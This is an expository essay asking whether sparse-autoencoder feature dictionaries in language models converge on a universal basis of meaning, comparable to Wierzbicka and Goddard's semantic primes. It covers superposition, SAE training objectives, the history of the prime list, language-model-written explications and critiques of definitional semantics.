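# Do Learned Feature Dictionaries Converge on a Universal Basis of Meaning?

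## What would a universal basis of meaning be?

A universal basis of meaning is a hypothetical set of simple concepts that all minds or languages share and that combine to form all other concepts. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that human beings share such a set, which he called the alphabet of human thoughts. Its letters would be the concepts that no definition can make clearer. According to Couturat, in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), Leibniz wanted to give each simple idea its own sign and write complex ideas as combinations of those signs, as in algebra, so that people could reason by calculating. He never carried out the plan. The Polish linguist Andrzej Bogusławski revived the idea in the 1960s, and Anna Wierzbicka published a first list of 14 candidates in 1972. Wierzbicka (2021), in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years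 later*, puts the number at 65 and holds that the list is now complete. She and her colleague Cliff Goddard call these meanings semantic primes; GOOD, WANT and KNOW are among them. In their theory, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), they use the primes to paraphrase all other words.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have begun a similar search inside language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model computes with long lists of numbers that people cannot read, and interpretability researchers try to translate them into concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that if some directions in the space of those numbers carry meaning, it is natural to expect a "basic set" of directions that generates the more complex ones. They trained a small network to find it. The result is a feature dictionary, a list of directions that each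 have a rule for switching on. People can name many of these directions, such as ones for Arabic script or DNA sequences. The engineers use numerical optimisation where the linguists use paraphrase, but both hope that a great many meanings will turn out to be combinations of more basic ones.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for the current token, called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the activation has 768 numbers. A list of *n* numbers is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in *n*-dimensional space.

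The working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation *x* as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is an arrow of length one standing for a feature and $a_i$ is a weight for how strongly that feature is present. The best-known illustration comes from older systems that assign one vector to each word: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen".

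To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that neural networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, which it called superposition. In one experiment, a tiny network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network added more features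 at other angles. This causes interference, since an active feature also looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, but the interference is small if the neighbours are rarely active together. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition large language models contain.

If superposition is common, nobody can find a model's concepts by inspecting its neurons one at a time. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition also means there are more candidate directions than dimensions, so the equation above has more unknowns than constraints and the same activation can be decomposed in many ways. Choosing one decomposition requires a further condition, usually that it have as few active features as possible.

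### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that puts this condition into practice. Its first half, the encoder, looks at an activation *x* and computes a weight for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that an entry is either off or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions $d_i$ of the entries that are on:

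$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the size of each weight, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some designs instead enforce sparsity by other means, such as keeping only the *k* largest weights.

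Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest dictionary's entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about twelve million working entries, far more than one would expect of an alphabet. The linguists' idea of simplicity is a short list, even if paraphrases become long, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few entries at once, even if the list is enormous.

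The encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the best sparse decomposition exactly is computationally very hard, and the encoder makes only one quick pass. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage, because a stronger search might find features that the language model itself cannot use. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats it as a defect, because an encoder this simple probably cannot reach the solutions with mathematical guarantees of uniqueness.

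### What the sparsity penalty rewards

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the original aim, which is for the dictionary to contain a direction that nearly matches each feature the network uses. The loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, and a small example is enough to show how this differs from measuring the match.

Two different dictionaries can perfectly reconstruct the activation (3, 4) in a two-dimensional space. The first has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights 3 and 4. The second has the single entry (0.6, 0.8), also of length one, with weight 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the training objective favors the second. Counting active entries gives the same result, since the first dictionary uses two and the second uses one. If (1, 0) stands for "blue"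 and (0, 1) for "square", the objective favors a single entry for the compound "blue square" over separate entries for its parts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example. A dictionary of three colours and three shapes needs six simple entries, two of them active for each object. A dictionary with one entry per combination needs nine, but only one is active at a time. Dictionary size limits the tendency to use combinations, since four attributes of three values each have 12 simple parts but 81 combinations. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, which counts against the hope that a big enough dictionary will arrive at the simple parts.

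This also happens in training. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) built data from two pairs of features, with exactly one member of each pair present at a time. Their autoencoders mostly learned the combinations. Of the five training runs they plotted for one setting, only one found any of the original features. Commenters on the post reasonably objected that the autoencoder receives only the data points, not the axes the experimenters had in mind. In the first data set, the points lay exactly along the diagonals, so the combinations were arguably the real features. One co-author agreed about that data set.

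The objection applies to (3, 4) as well. If a model only ever produces "blue" and "square" together and in that proportion, nothing in its activations marks them as separate parts. They must sometimes occur apart to be distinguished. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with four features that fired independently, and an autoencoder with four entries recovered all four perfectly. When one feature fired only in the presence of another, the autoencoder mixed up their entries, because a single merged entry incurred a smaller penalty than two. The autoencoder had no spare entries for compounds, which made recovery somewhat easier. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also proves that the true features are fully recovered as they become so rare that two almost never occur at once. A token with a couple of hundred active features is far from meeting that condition.

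Sparsity seems to recover simple parts when the parts are rare and vary independently, and to tend towards compounds when the parts occur together, as concepts in ordinary text very often do. Researchers who want simple parts may have to train for them explicitly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) does so by adding a third term to the loss, which penalises entries that a second, smaller autoencoder can rebuild from shared pieces.

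### Four tests

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. The linguists' claim adds a fourth property, universality. A set can have one of these properties without the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

A set is *unique* if no other set would work equally well, ignoring trivial differences such as the order of the entries. Good reconstruction is not evidence of uniqueness. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild every point in the plane, and so can the same pair rotated by any angle. Sparsity can narrow the choice, and a classical result describes when it does. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the rest. If the spark exceeds 2*m*, then no activation has two different recipes of *m* or fewer entries, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve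 Feature Consistency* (2025) explains. For example, a dictionary made up of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3, so recipes with one entry are unique. Recipes with two entries may not be, since the point (1.6, 0.8) is 1 × (1, 0) plus 1 × (0.6, 0.8), and also 1.6 × (1, 0) plus 0.8 × (0, 1).

Even a high spark guarantees unique recipes only for a given dictionary. Guaranteeing that the dictionary itself is unique takes much stronger assumptions about the data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* says it is poorly understood whether real SAEs meet even the conditions for unique recipes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption that the data came from sparse features and asks what an optimal dictionary must look like without it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against assuming that an SAE reveals "the"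 unique feature basis.

A set is *complete* if it leaves nothing out. For primes, this means that every word in every language has a paraphrase in the primes. For a feature dictionary, it means that every concept the model uses has an entry or a combination of entries. This is a stronger requirement than low reconstruction error, because omitting a rare concept adds very little to the average error. Completeness also matters for safety, because checking that a model lacks some concept requires a full list of the concepts it has. Elhage and colleagues hoped that solving superposition would supply such a list.

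An *atomic* unit does not divide into simpler units of the same kind. Leibniz argued that atoms of meaning must exist because explanations would never end unless they reached concepts that explain themselves. Wierzbicka (2011), in *Common language of all people*, adopts this argument for NSM. But even if every chain of definitions must end, different chains could end in different places. In logic, one can define "or" from "and" and "not", or "and" from "or" and "not", and neither starting pair is more fundamental. Leibniz himself came to doubt that people can recognise an absolutely primitive concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, he was willing to settle for terms that are primitive "relatively to us". A feature that no current method can split would be atomic in that weaker sense.

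A set is *universal* if it recurs wherever there is meaning to express. NSM requires every language to have an exponent (a word, affix or phrase) that expresses each prime. The corresponding claim about feature dictionaries is that different models, working in different languages, contain the same features.

A list that passed all four tests would still be only a vocabulary. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a sum of vectors has no order, so adding the vectors for a duck, a capybara and perching gives the same result whichever animal is on top. NSM has a grammar for its primes, so it can express who did what to whom. If a language model represents roles by transforming a feature's vector, with one direction for "duck" above and another for "duck" below, a sparse autoencoder will list the two as separate entries. In Wattenberg and Viégas's idealised case, *m* concepts in two roles give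 2*m* dictionary entries. They leave open whether real models do this, but if so, a dictionary has more entries than concepts.

### Three senses of convergence

When people ask whether dictionaries "converge", they may have any of three comparisons in mind.

The narrowest kind of agreement is between training runs on the same model that differ only in their seed, the random starting point. Researchers match the entries of two dictionaries by cosine similarity and count how many have a close partner. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on the loss as well as the model. On GPT-2, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding one penalty term raised the share of the 50 most important features that recur across seeds from 11% to 98%, with slightly better reconstruction. Runs can also agree on a compound, since every seed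 would find (0.6, 0.8) if the loss were lowest there.

One can also compare dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. If a model has a fixed stock of features, a growing dictionary should eventually stop finding new ones, as Wierzbicka's list grew for decades and then stopped at 65 in 2014. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They counted an entry in a larger dictionary as new if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller one was below 0.7. For another model, Gemma 2 2B, they used a threshold of 0.4, so the number of "new" features depends partly on a judgement about the threshold.

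Testing whether features are universal requires comparing them across different models or human languages. Cosine similarity can't directly compare features from two models. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply an arbitrary invertible transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically even though all its directions have changed. Researchers therefore have to compare features by what they do, for example by which texts activate them. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they took the recurrence of similar features in separately trained models as a sign that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

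## How are words defined with semantic primes?

In NSM, a word's definition, called an explication, is a short text that can replace the word without changing the meaning of the sentence. Linguists build it from semantic primes and, where primes alone would make it too long, a few words they have already defined. In *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, Goddard (2002) defines "X was watching Y" roughly as "for some time X was doing something, because X wanted to see whatever happened in that place, and by doing this X could see Y". The original wording uses little besides DO, THINK, WANT, SEE, HAPPEN, CAN, BECAUSE and some expressions for time and place. An ordinary dictionary might define "watch" as "observe" and "observe" as "watch", which doesn't help a reader who knows neither word.

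### From 14 primes to 65

Bogusławski set out the idea in a 1963 paper, which a linguistics journal rejected, and in a talk at Warsaw University the next year. Wierzbicka heard the talk, and in 1972 she published *Semantic Primitives*, which proposed 14 candidate primes. Goddard traces ten of the later primes to that book: I, YOU, SOMEONE, SOMETHING, PART, THIS, SAY, HAPPEN, WANT and FEEL. The 1972 set also had "don't want" in place of NOT and "imagine" in place of IF.

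Wierzbicka believed that one could in principle find the primes by studying a single language deeply enough, but that one lifetime was too short. She moved to Australia in 1973, where colleagues and students began testing the primes on languages such as Yankunytjatjara, Arrernte, Ewe and Chinese. From the mid-1980s the list grew steadily. The linguists added a word when they kept needing it to define other words and could not paraphrase it. By the early 1990s they had added KNOW, THINK, GOOD, BAD, BECAUSE and about twenty others. Wierzbicka's *Semantics: Primes and Universals* (1996) proposed most of the next group, including SEE, HEAR, BODY, LIVE, DIE and TRUE. The table in *Meaning and Universal Grammar*, which Goddard and Wierzbicka edited in 2002, has 59 entries, and by 2006 the list had 61.

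Definitions written with an unfinished list are provisional. Wierzbicka (1995), in *Universal semantic primitives as a basis for lexical semantics*, accepted this, and called the foundations of the field "somewhat shaky" until the search was over. Gladkova and Larina (2018), in *Anna Wierzbicka, Words and the World*, give the list as it now stands, with a tilde between variants of the same prime:

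| Category | Primes |
|---|---|
| Substantives | I, YOU, PEOPLE, SOMEONE, BODY, SOMETHING~THING |
| Relational substantives | PARTS, KINDS |
| Determiners | THIS, OTHER~ELSE, THE SAME |
| Quantifiers | ALL, SOME, MUCH~MANY, LITTLE~FEW, ONE, TWO |
| Evaluators | GOOD, BAD |
| Descriptors | BIG, SMALL |
| Mental predicates | SEE, HEAR, THINK, KNOW, FEEL, WANT, DON'T WANT |
| Speech | SAY, TRUE, WORDS |
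| Actions, events, movement | MOVE, DO, HAPPEN |
| Location, existence, specification | THERE IS, BE (SOMEWHERE), BE (SOMEONE/SOMETHING) |
| Possession | (IS) MINE |
| Life and death | LIVE, DIE |
| Time | BEFORE, NOW, AFTER, WHEN~TIME, MOMENT, A SHORT TIME, A LONG TIME, FOR SOME TIME |
| Place | HERE, WHERE~PLACE, NEAR, FAR, ABOVE, BELOW, INSIDE, SIDE, TOUCH |
| Logical concepts | IF, BECAUSE, CAN, MAYBE, NOT |
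| Intensifier, augmentor | VERY, MORE |
| Similarity | LIKE~AS |

The current table adds six primes to the 2002 table (LITTLE~FEW, DON'T WANT, MOMENT, TOUCH and two senses of BE) and drops HAVE. In 2014 Wierzbicka and Goddard replaced HAVE with BE SOMEONE'S, and soon afterwards with MINE, as in "it is mine". They now prefer the name HAVE PARTS to PART. Of the two oddities of 1972, "imagine" never returned, but "don't want", which is absent from the 2002 table, is back in the current one, this time alongside NOT. The total has stayed at 65 since 2014, though the contents have changed slightly.

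### Two tests for a new prime

The main test for a semantic prime is that nobody can paraphrase it in simpler terms without circularity. For SAY, the most promising paraphrase is "X did something because X wanted Y to know something". Goddard rejects it because it also describes too many silent actions. Someone who leaves a light on so that a neighbour will know they are at home fits it without saying anything. For GOOD, the obvious paraphrases are "I want this" and "people want this". But calling something good presents the judgement as more than somebody's wish, and neither paraphrase works in a sentence like "X said something good about Y".

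Semantic primes are indefinable, but they need not be logically independent. X is above Y exactly when Y is below X, so a logician would keep one of the two words and use it to define the other. Goddard keeps both ABOVE and BELOW because each presents the relation from a different perspective, and keeps both GOOD and BAD because "not bad" is weaker than "good". The list is therefore not the smallest set from which the rest could be derived, and Goddard did not intend it to be.

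Failing to find a paraphrase for a word doesn't prove that none exists. Goddard grants this, but argues that the oldest primes have the strongest claim because they have survived the most attempts to paraphrase them. Linguists have also made the opposite mistake: according to the abstract of a 2003 survey in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for What is NSM?*, they used to explicate HAPPEN before they decided that it was a prime. That is hard to reconcile with Goddard's dating of HAPPEN to the 1972 set, but it suggests that linguists can accept an explication for a while and later find that it fails.

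The second test is whether every language has an exponent for the prime. Ideally, linguists would analyse many languages independently, each down to its own indefinable core, and then compare the cores. Goddard says nobody has done this for a range of languages because the work would take too long. Researchers instead start from the list that Wierzbicka and others derived from English and other European languages, and look for matches in other languages. This method can show that a language lacks a proposed prime, but it is much less likely to find a prime that European languages lack.

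Most English exponents have several senses, so searching for a single word works poorly. For example, the prime MOVE is the sense in "I can't move", not the one in "her words moved me". Fieldworkers therefore ask how speakers would express whole sentences, known as canonical contexts, that make the intended sense clear. NSM Approach, a website of materials for the theory, lists 150 such sentences.

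Often one form covers two primes, and the fieldworker has to show from the language's grammar that it has two meanings. In Samoan, *fai* can mean either DO or SAY, but it takes a subject with ergative marking (a special form for the one who acts) only when it means DO. Bunuba, an Aboriginal language of north-west Australia, is a harder case. Its root *ma-* can mean SAY, DO, THINK, FEEL or HAPPEN. The linguist Emily Knight asked speakers how they would say "I know what you said but what are you thinking?" They added a word for "mouth" or "words" to express SAY, and the word for "head" to express THINK. Knight concluded that Bunuba has both meanings, but Alan Rumsey, another specialist, treats the root as having only one.

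The first large check, a volume that Goddard and Wierzbicka edited in 1994, covered 39 of the primes in a sample with only one European language, French. Contributors found exponents for nearly all of them in nearly all the languages. One contributor, Pawley (1994), in *Kalam exponents of lexical and semantic primitives*, easily matched most primes in Kalam, a Papuan language, but found two partial equivalents for WANT and only words with a more general meaning for KNOW, FEEL, SAY and IF. The 2002 volumes then checked the whole list and its grammar in six languages. According to Griffith University's *Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM)*, linguists have applied the approach to over 30 languages. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, refer to evidence from more than 90, presumably including partial checks.

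### Exponents and sentence frames

An exponent can be a word, a phrase or part of a word. English expresses A LONG TIME with a phrase where Malay has the word *lama*, and Yankunytjatjara expresses BECAUSE with a suffix, *-nguru*. The part of speech can also differ between languages. INSIDE is a preposition in English, a noun in Longgu and a verb in Cayuga. Goddard counts "someone" as semantically simple, even though it contains "some" and "one", because its meaning is not a combination of theirs.

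One prime can also have several exponents in the same language, which NSM linguists call allolexes. English has "I" and "me", and *The Chart of French NSM Semantic Primes* (Junker 2015) lists JE, ME and MOI. Some critics suspect that this idea makes it too easy to claim an exponent where there is none. Goddard replies that anyone can refute a claim of allolexy with a paraphrase that shows the two words differ in meaning. For example, "want" and "intend" are not allolexes, because intending involves thinking about what one will do, which wanting doesn't require. Conversely, a single word can combine several primes, as "can't" combines CAN and NOT. Such a word is called a portmanteau. The Minnan language of Taiwan has eight negative words, most of them portmanteaus.

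Linguists must take the same care with differences in inflection. "I did something bad" combines DO with a past tense, whereas Malay *buat* can mean either "do" or "did". In an explication, linguists therefore state the past separately, as "at some time before this". English grammar then requires "did", but the Malay and English versions match because that form adds nothing to the meaning.

The primes also have a grammar. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) lists the sentence frames each prime can occur in. SAY can take an addressee ("to someone"), a topic ("about something") and the words spoken. FEEL can take "something good" or "something bad", the part of the body where one feels it, or the person one feels it towards. But FEEL has no frame with "about", so an explication may not contain "she felt good about it", even though English allows it. The chart also excludes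 "and", "or", "make", relative clauses, comparatives and indirect speech because they are not universal.

Because these restrictions don't allow someone to FEEL something about an event, writers of emotion explications usually describe a thought first and then a feeling that the thought causes. In the explication of "happy" that Gladkova and Larina reproduce, a person thinks for some time that many good things are happening as they want, that they can do many things as they want, and that this is good. Because of this, they feel something good, as people often do when they think such thoughts. Gladkova and Larina print a Russian version beside the English one to show that such a text can be translated with nothing lost or added, but the Russian leaves out a "now" that the English has in the line about doing many things. This is probably a slip, since Russian has an exponent for NOW, but it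 is easy to miss even in a text of half a dozen lines.

### Semantic molecules

Spelling everything out in primes would make some explications unmanageable. NSM linguists therefore also use semantic molecules, which are words they explicate separately, then use as units in other explications and mark with [m]. Wierzbicka's explication of "head" describes a part of people's bodies: it is round [m] and big, it is above everything else, a person can move it at will, and people can think because they have it. Apart from "round", the description needs only primes. The explication of "round" must not mention heads, or the definitions would be circular.

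Proposed molecules that may occur in all or most languages include "hands", "eyes", "long", "sharp", "mother" and "children". Others are specific to particular cultures. Because explications can use molecules as well as primes, their vocabulary is often larger than 65 words. The claim about the primes is that the chain of definitions ends with them. A feature dictionary is a single list of entries without such levels.

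### Testing a definition of "break"

Many semanticists define the verb in "Pete broke the window" as "cause to break", which leaves the "break" in the definition unexplained. Goddard's explication has three lines, with X for Pete and Y for the window.

1. "X did something to Y." This makes Pete the one who acts and the window what he acts on. It leaves open whether he threw a stone or leaned on the glass, as the original sentence does. DO has a frame with "to", so the line is grammatical in NSM.
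2. "Because of this, something happened to Y at this time." HAPPEN supplies the change in the window, and BECAUSE connects it to what Pete did. If the window had cracked by itself while he was dusting it, the first line would be true and this one false.
3. "Because of this, after this Y was not one thing any more." The last line gives the result with NOT, ONE, SOMETHING (in its variant "thing") and MORE.

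To test the explication, one substitutes it for the verb in many sentences and asks native speakers whether the meaning has changed. It works well for windows, plates and sticks, but it is too broad because it also fits "Pete took the clock apart". All three lines are true of the clock, since Pete did something to it and it was no longer one thing, yet he need not have broken it. A later version adds two lines, that the event happened in one moment and that people can think of the object as something that can't be one thing any more. Neither is true of the clock, because Pete worked slowly and could put it back together. The first added line uses the prime MOMENT, which was not yet in the 2002 table.

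A definition can also be too narrow. "Pete broke the radio" may be true of a radio that is still in one piece. Goddard avoids this problem by offering the explication for only one sense of "break", perhaps the central one, so the radio needs a second explication. This is reasonable, since words do have several senses, but the linguist has to justify each split, because otherwise one could answer any counterexample by declaring a new sense.

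Explications can also be tested against usage. Baartmans and colleagues compare published explications of "ill" and "sick". The main difference is that the one for "ill" includes the words "not a short time". If that is right, "ill" should be less common than "sick" near expressions for short periods, which anyone could check in a large collection of texts.

### Explications written by language models

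Experienced NSM linguists can spend weeks or months on one explication. Baartmans and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could write a usable draft from a word and a few example sentences. Too few human explications were freely available to train on, so they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write more than 440,000 candidates for 88,078 word senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. They scored the candidates automatically. Fewer than 15% scored high enough to keep, and a limit of two per sense reduced these to about 44,000. They kept a separate set of 149 words for testing.

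The score has two parts. Legality measures how far a text keeps to the permitted vocabulary:

$$\text{legality} = 10 \times \frac{\text{primes} - \text{molecules}}{\text{total words}}$$

Any word that is neither a prime nor a common grammatical word counts as a molecule. A text made only of primes scores 10.

Substitutability is an attempt to automate the test with sentences. The program hides the target word in an ambiguous passage and measures the probability that a grader model assigns to it, with and without the explication. The rise in log-probability is $\Delta_{\text{base}}$. Next, the program removes the last two lines of the explication one by one. If those lines were doing any work, the probability should fall, so the average change, $\Delta_{\text{min}}$, should be negative. Finally, it restores the explication and removes sentences from the passage. A fall in probability here,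 a negative $\Delta_{\text{ent}}$, suggests that the passage was supplying something the explication had missed. If the word is "cry", for example, and the prediction gets worse without a sentence about feeling sad, then the explication probably left out the sadness. The three results combine into

$$\text{substitutability} = \text{average of } \min(40,\; \Delta_{\text{base}} - \Delta_{\text{min}} + \Delta_{\text{ent}})$$

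over several passages and three grader models. The overall score is twice the sum of legality and substitutability, or zero if the text contains the word it defines.

Baartmans and colleagues trained two small models, DeepNSM-1B and DeepNSM-8B, and compared them with general models of the time and with WordNet's definitions.

| Source of the definition | Overall | Legality | Substitutability | Primes as share of words |
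|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet definitions | 13.4 | −4.7 | 12.14 | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 2.3 | 7.86 | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2 | 5.1 | 6.40 | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 4.6 | 6.95 | 59.9% |
| DeepNSM-1B | 23.2 | 5.1 | 7.02 | 61.9% |
| DeepNSM-8B | 24.6 | 5.4 | 7.34 | 63.9% |

The trained models have the highest overall scores, but the margins are small, and the team had used the same score to select the training data. When trained on unselected explications, the 8B model scored 22.2, no better than the Gemini model that had written them.

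The WordNet definitions have by far the highest substitutability. Baartmans and colleagues attribute this to poor use of primes and to circularity. Circularity cannot be the whole reason, because only 10% of the definitions contain the word they define. Even if each of those had scored the maximum of 40, the others would still average about 9, well above the score of any language model. Some of the gap may exist because the graders were trained on dictionary definitions. A text in ordinary vocabulary also seems likely to identify a word more precisely than one in primes. The measure rewards this, but identifying a word is easier than defining it. For example, "Dogs chase this" may lead a reader to "cat" without saying what a cat is.

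The trained models had a clearer lead in human judgement. In a blind ranking by the team, the two DeepNSM models together took first place 46% of the time, against 28% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini. The 8B DeepNSM model alone took first place 33% of the time. In one faulty definition, GPT-4o explained "rough" using "contact" and "points", which are not primes, and the result suited "pointy" better.

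The team also tested whether explications survive translation. They used Google Translate to turn each text into one of five languages with little training data and then back into English, and measured word overlap with the original using BLEU, a standard score that runs to 100. For Kinyarwanda, WordNet definitions scored 35.1 and DeepNSM-8B's explications scored 55.6. For Dzongkha the difference was much smaller, 19.6 against 23.3, and explications from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher, at 23.8, despite using far fewer primes. A high score also doesn't show that the Kinyarwanda or Dzongkha text was good, since a program can recover common English words from a clumsy translation.

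None of these tests checks the grammar of the primes. A model could write "feel good about" or use a relative clause with little effect on its legality score. Baartmans and colleagues list the grammatical rules as future work and advise checking the machine-written explications before relying on them.

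## Do semantic primes survive their critics?

Critics have questioned every part of NSM: that words have definitions, that a paraphrase captures a meaning, that all languages share the primes, that a short list is enough, and that no other list would do as well. In *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives*, Goddard (1998) replied that many of them had refuted a theory other than NSM. He is right about several famous objections, but others do weaken NSM's claims.

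### "Kill" and "cause to die"

Semanticists once commonly defined "kill" as "cause to die". In 1970 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave three arguments against this definition. Harley (2004) illustrates them and tries to answer them in *Fodor & decomposition*. The best known is about time. English speakers can say that John caused Bill to die on Saturday by poisoning him on Friday, but not that John killed Bill on Saturday by poisoning him on Friday. "Cause to die" describes two events, which can have different dates, but "kill" allows only one date.

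Phrases with "by" show a similar difference. In "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue", Bill may be the one who swallowed his tongue, but in "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue", it must be John. Finally, "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so" is good English, but "John killed Mary, and it surprised me that she did so" is not, apparently because "did so" cannot refer to the dying alone when the verb is "kill".

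These examples refute the definition by NSM's own standards, since the phrase cannot replace the verb in every sentence. But Wierzbicka reached the same conclusion, arguing in a 1975 paper that "kill" does not mean "cause to die", and NSM linguists define such verbs differently. *Explicating the English lexicon of 'doing and happening'* (Goddard and Wierzbicka 2016) covers 25 English verbs, including "kill". On the pattern of Goddard's explication of "break", a definition would begin with "X did something to Y" and "because of this, something happened to Y at this time", and would end with Y's death. John did something to Bill on Friday, so it would be wrong to date what he did to Saturday.

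But nothing in those lines stops anyone from attaching "on Saturday" to the last of them. Harley offers a grammatical explanation. "John killed Bill" has a single tense, which ties everything inside the verb to one time, whereas "caused Bill to die" has two verbs, each with its own tense position. A verb could therefore have hidden parts that can't be dated separately. "He emptied the bottle again" suggests that some verbs do have hidden parts. It can mean that he emptied the bottle twice, or that someone else emptied it the first time and it is now empty again. The second reading is easy to explain if "empty" contains a part for the result, which "again" can modify. Harley thinks "melt" has such a part too, but suspects that Fodor was right about "kill".

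Fodor's examples defeat one definition of "kill" but leave open whether there is a better one. "Cause to die" looks obviously correct until someone adds a date to the sentence. Few other explications have been tested in as many sentences, so they may have similar flaws that no one has noticed.

### The experiment against definitions

Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*, made a more general case. They proposed that the mind stores words like "kill" whole, together with rules such as "if X killed Y, then Y died". Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, describes their main experiment. If "kill" means "cause to die", then Mary in "John killed Mary" is, at some underlying level, the subject of "die", whereas in "John hit Mary" she is the object of "hit". People should then feel that "John" and "Mary" are less closely related in the first sentence than in the second.

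The experimenters had people rate how closely two words in a sentence were related. To check that such ratings can reveal hidden differences, they compared sentences like "John ate an apple", which relates John to an actual apple, with sentences like "John wanted an apple", which doesn't have to, and found that the ratings differed. They then compared verbs like "kill" with verbs like "hit", found no difference, and concluded that definitions have no psychological reality.

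Pitt objects that this was the wrong kind of check. The experimenters themselves say that the difference between eating and wanting an apple doesn't come from the definition of either verb. The ratings could therefore be sensitive to that difference but not to the structure of a definition. But a null result would have been just as hard to interpret without any check.

Goddard's reply is simpler and defends NSM more effectively. In an NSM explication, the line "X did something to Y" makes Y an object, just as in "hit". NSM therefore predicts equal ratings, which is what the experimenters found. The result doesn't count against NSM, but it doesn't support it either, since people would also give equal ratings if "kill" had no parts at all.

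Other experimenters found that people take no longer to process a supposedly complex word, such as "bachelor", than its definition. Goddard answers that NSM linguists never claimed that listeners break words down into primes. People may well process words as whole units and break them down only when someone asks what they mean. That is plausible, but if so, reaction times can't be evidence for an explication either. Pitt suggests timing people on a task that forces them to use definitions, such as judging whether a phrase is redundant.

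If "father" means "male parent", it follows that fathers are male, that "male father" is redundant and that "father" and "male parent" apply to the same people. Fodor and colleagues, who reject such definitions, have to state each of these as a separate fact. They also complained that nobody had explained how the undefined words at the bottom of a system of definitions get their meaning, but Pitt points out that if no word has a definition, every word raises that problem. The view that words have definitions therefore survives this attack fairly well as a claim about what words mean, but hardly at all as a claim about what happens in people's heads.

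### Is a paraphrase an analysis?

Riemer (2006), in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning*, admires many NSM definitions but doubts that they prove what their writers want them to prove. He imagines a Georgian chemist who speaks almost no English and wants to explain the Georgian word for water to an English speaker. She writes "H₂O", and he understands at once. The formula works because he already knows it, even though it is neither simpler than the word nor universal. Riemer concludes that a good explanation relies on what the listener knows, which differs from person to person, and doesn't need absolutely simple concepts.

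An NSM linguist could answer that the formula identifies the substance without giving the meaning of the word, since people talked about water long before chemistry. They could also answer that the primes are innate, so everyone already knows them. Riemer anticipates both answers. The first depends on a theory of what counts as meaning, which is the point in dispute, and the second assumes what the explications were supposed to help establish. Riemer concludes that nobody needs primitives. That seems too strong to me, but the example does show that an explanation can succeed without being an analysis.

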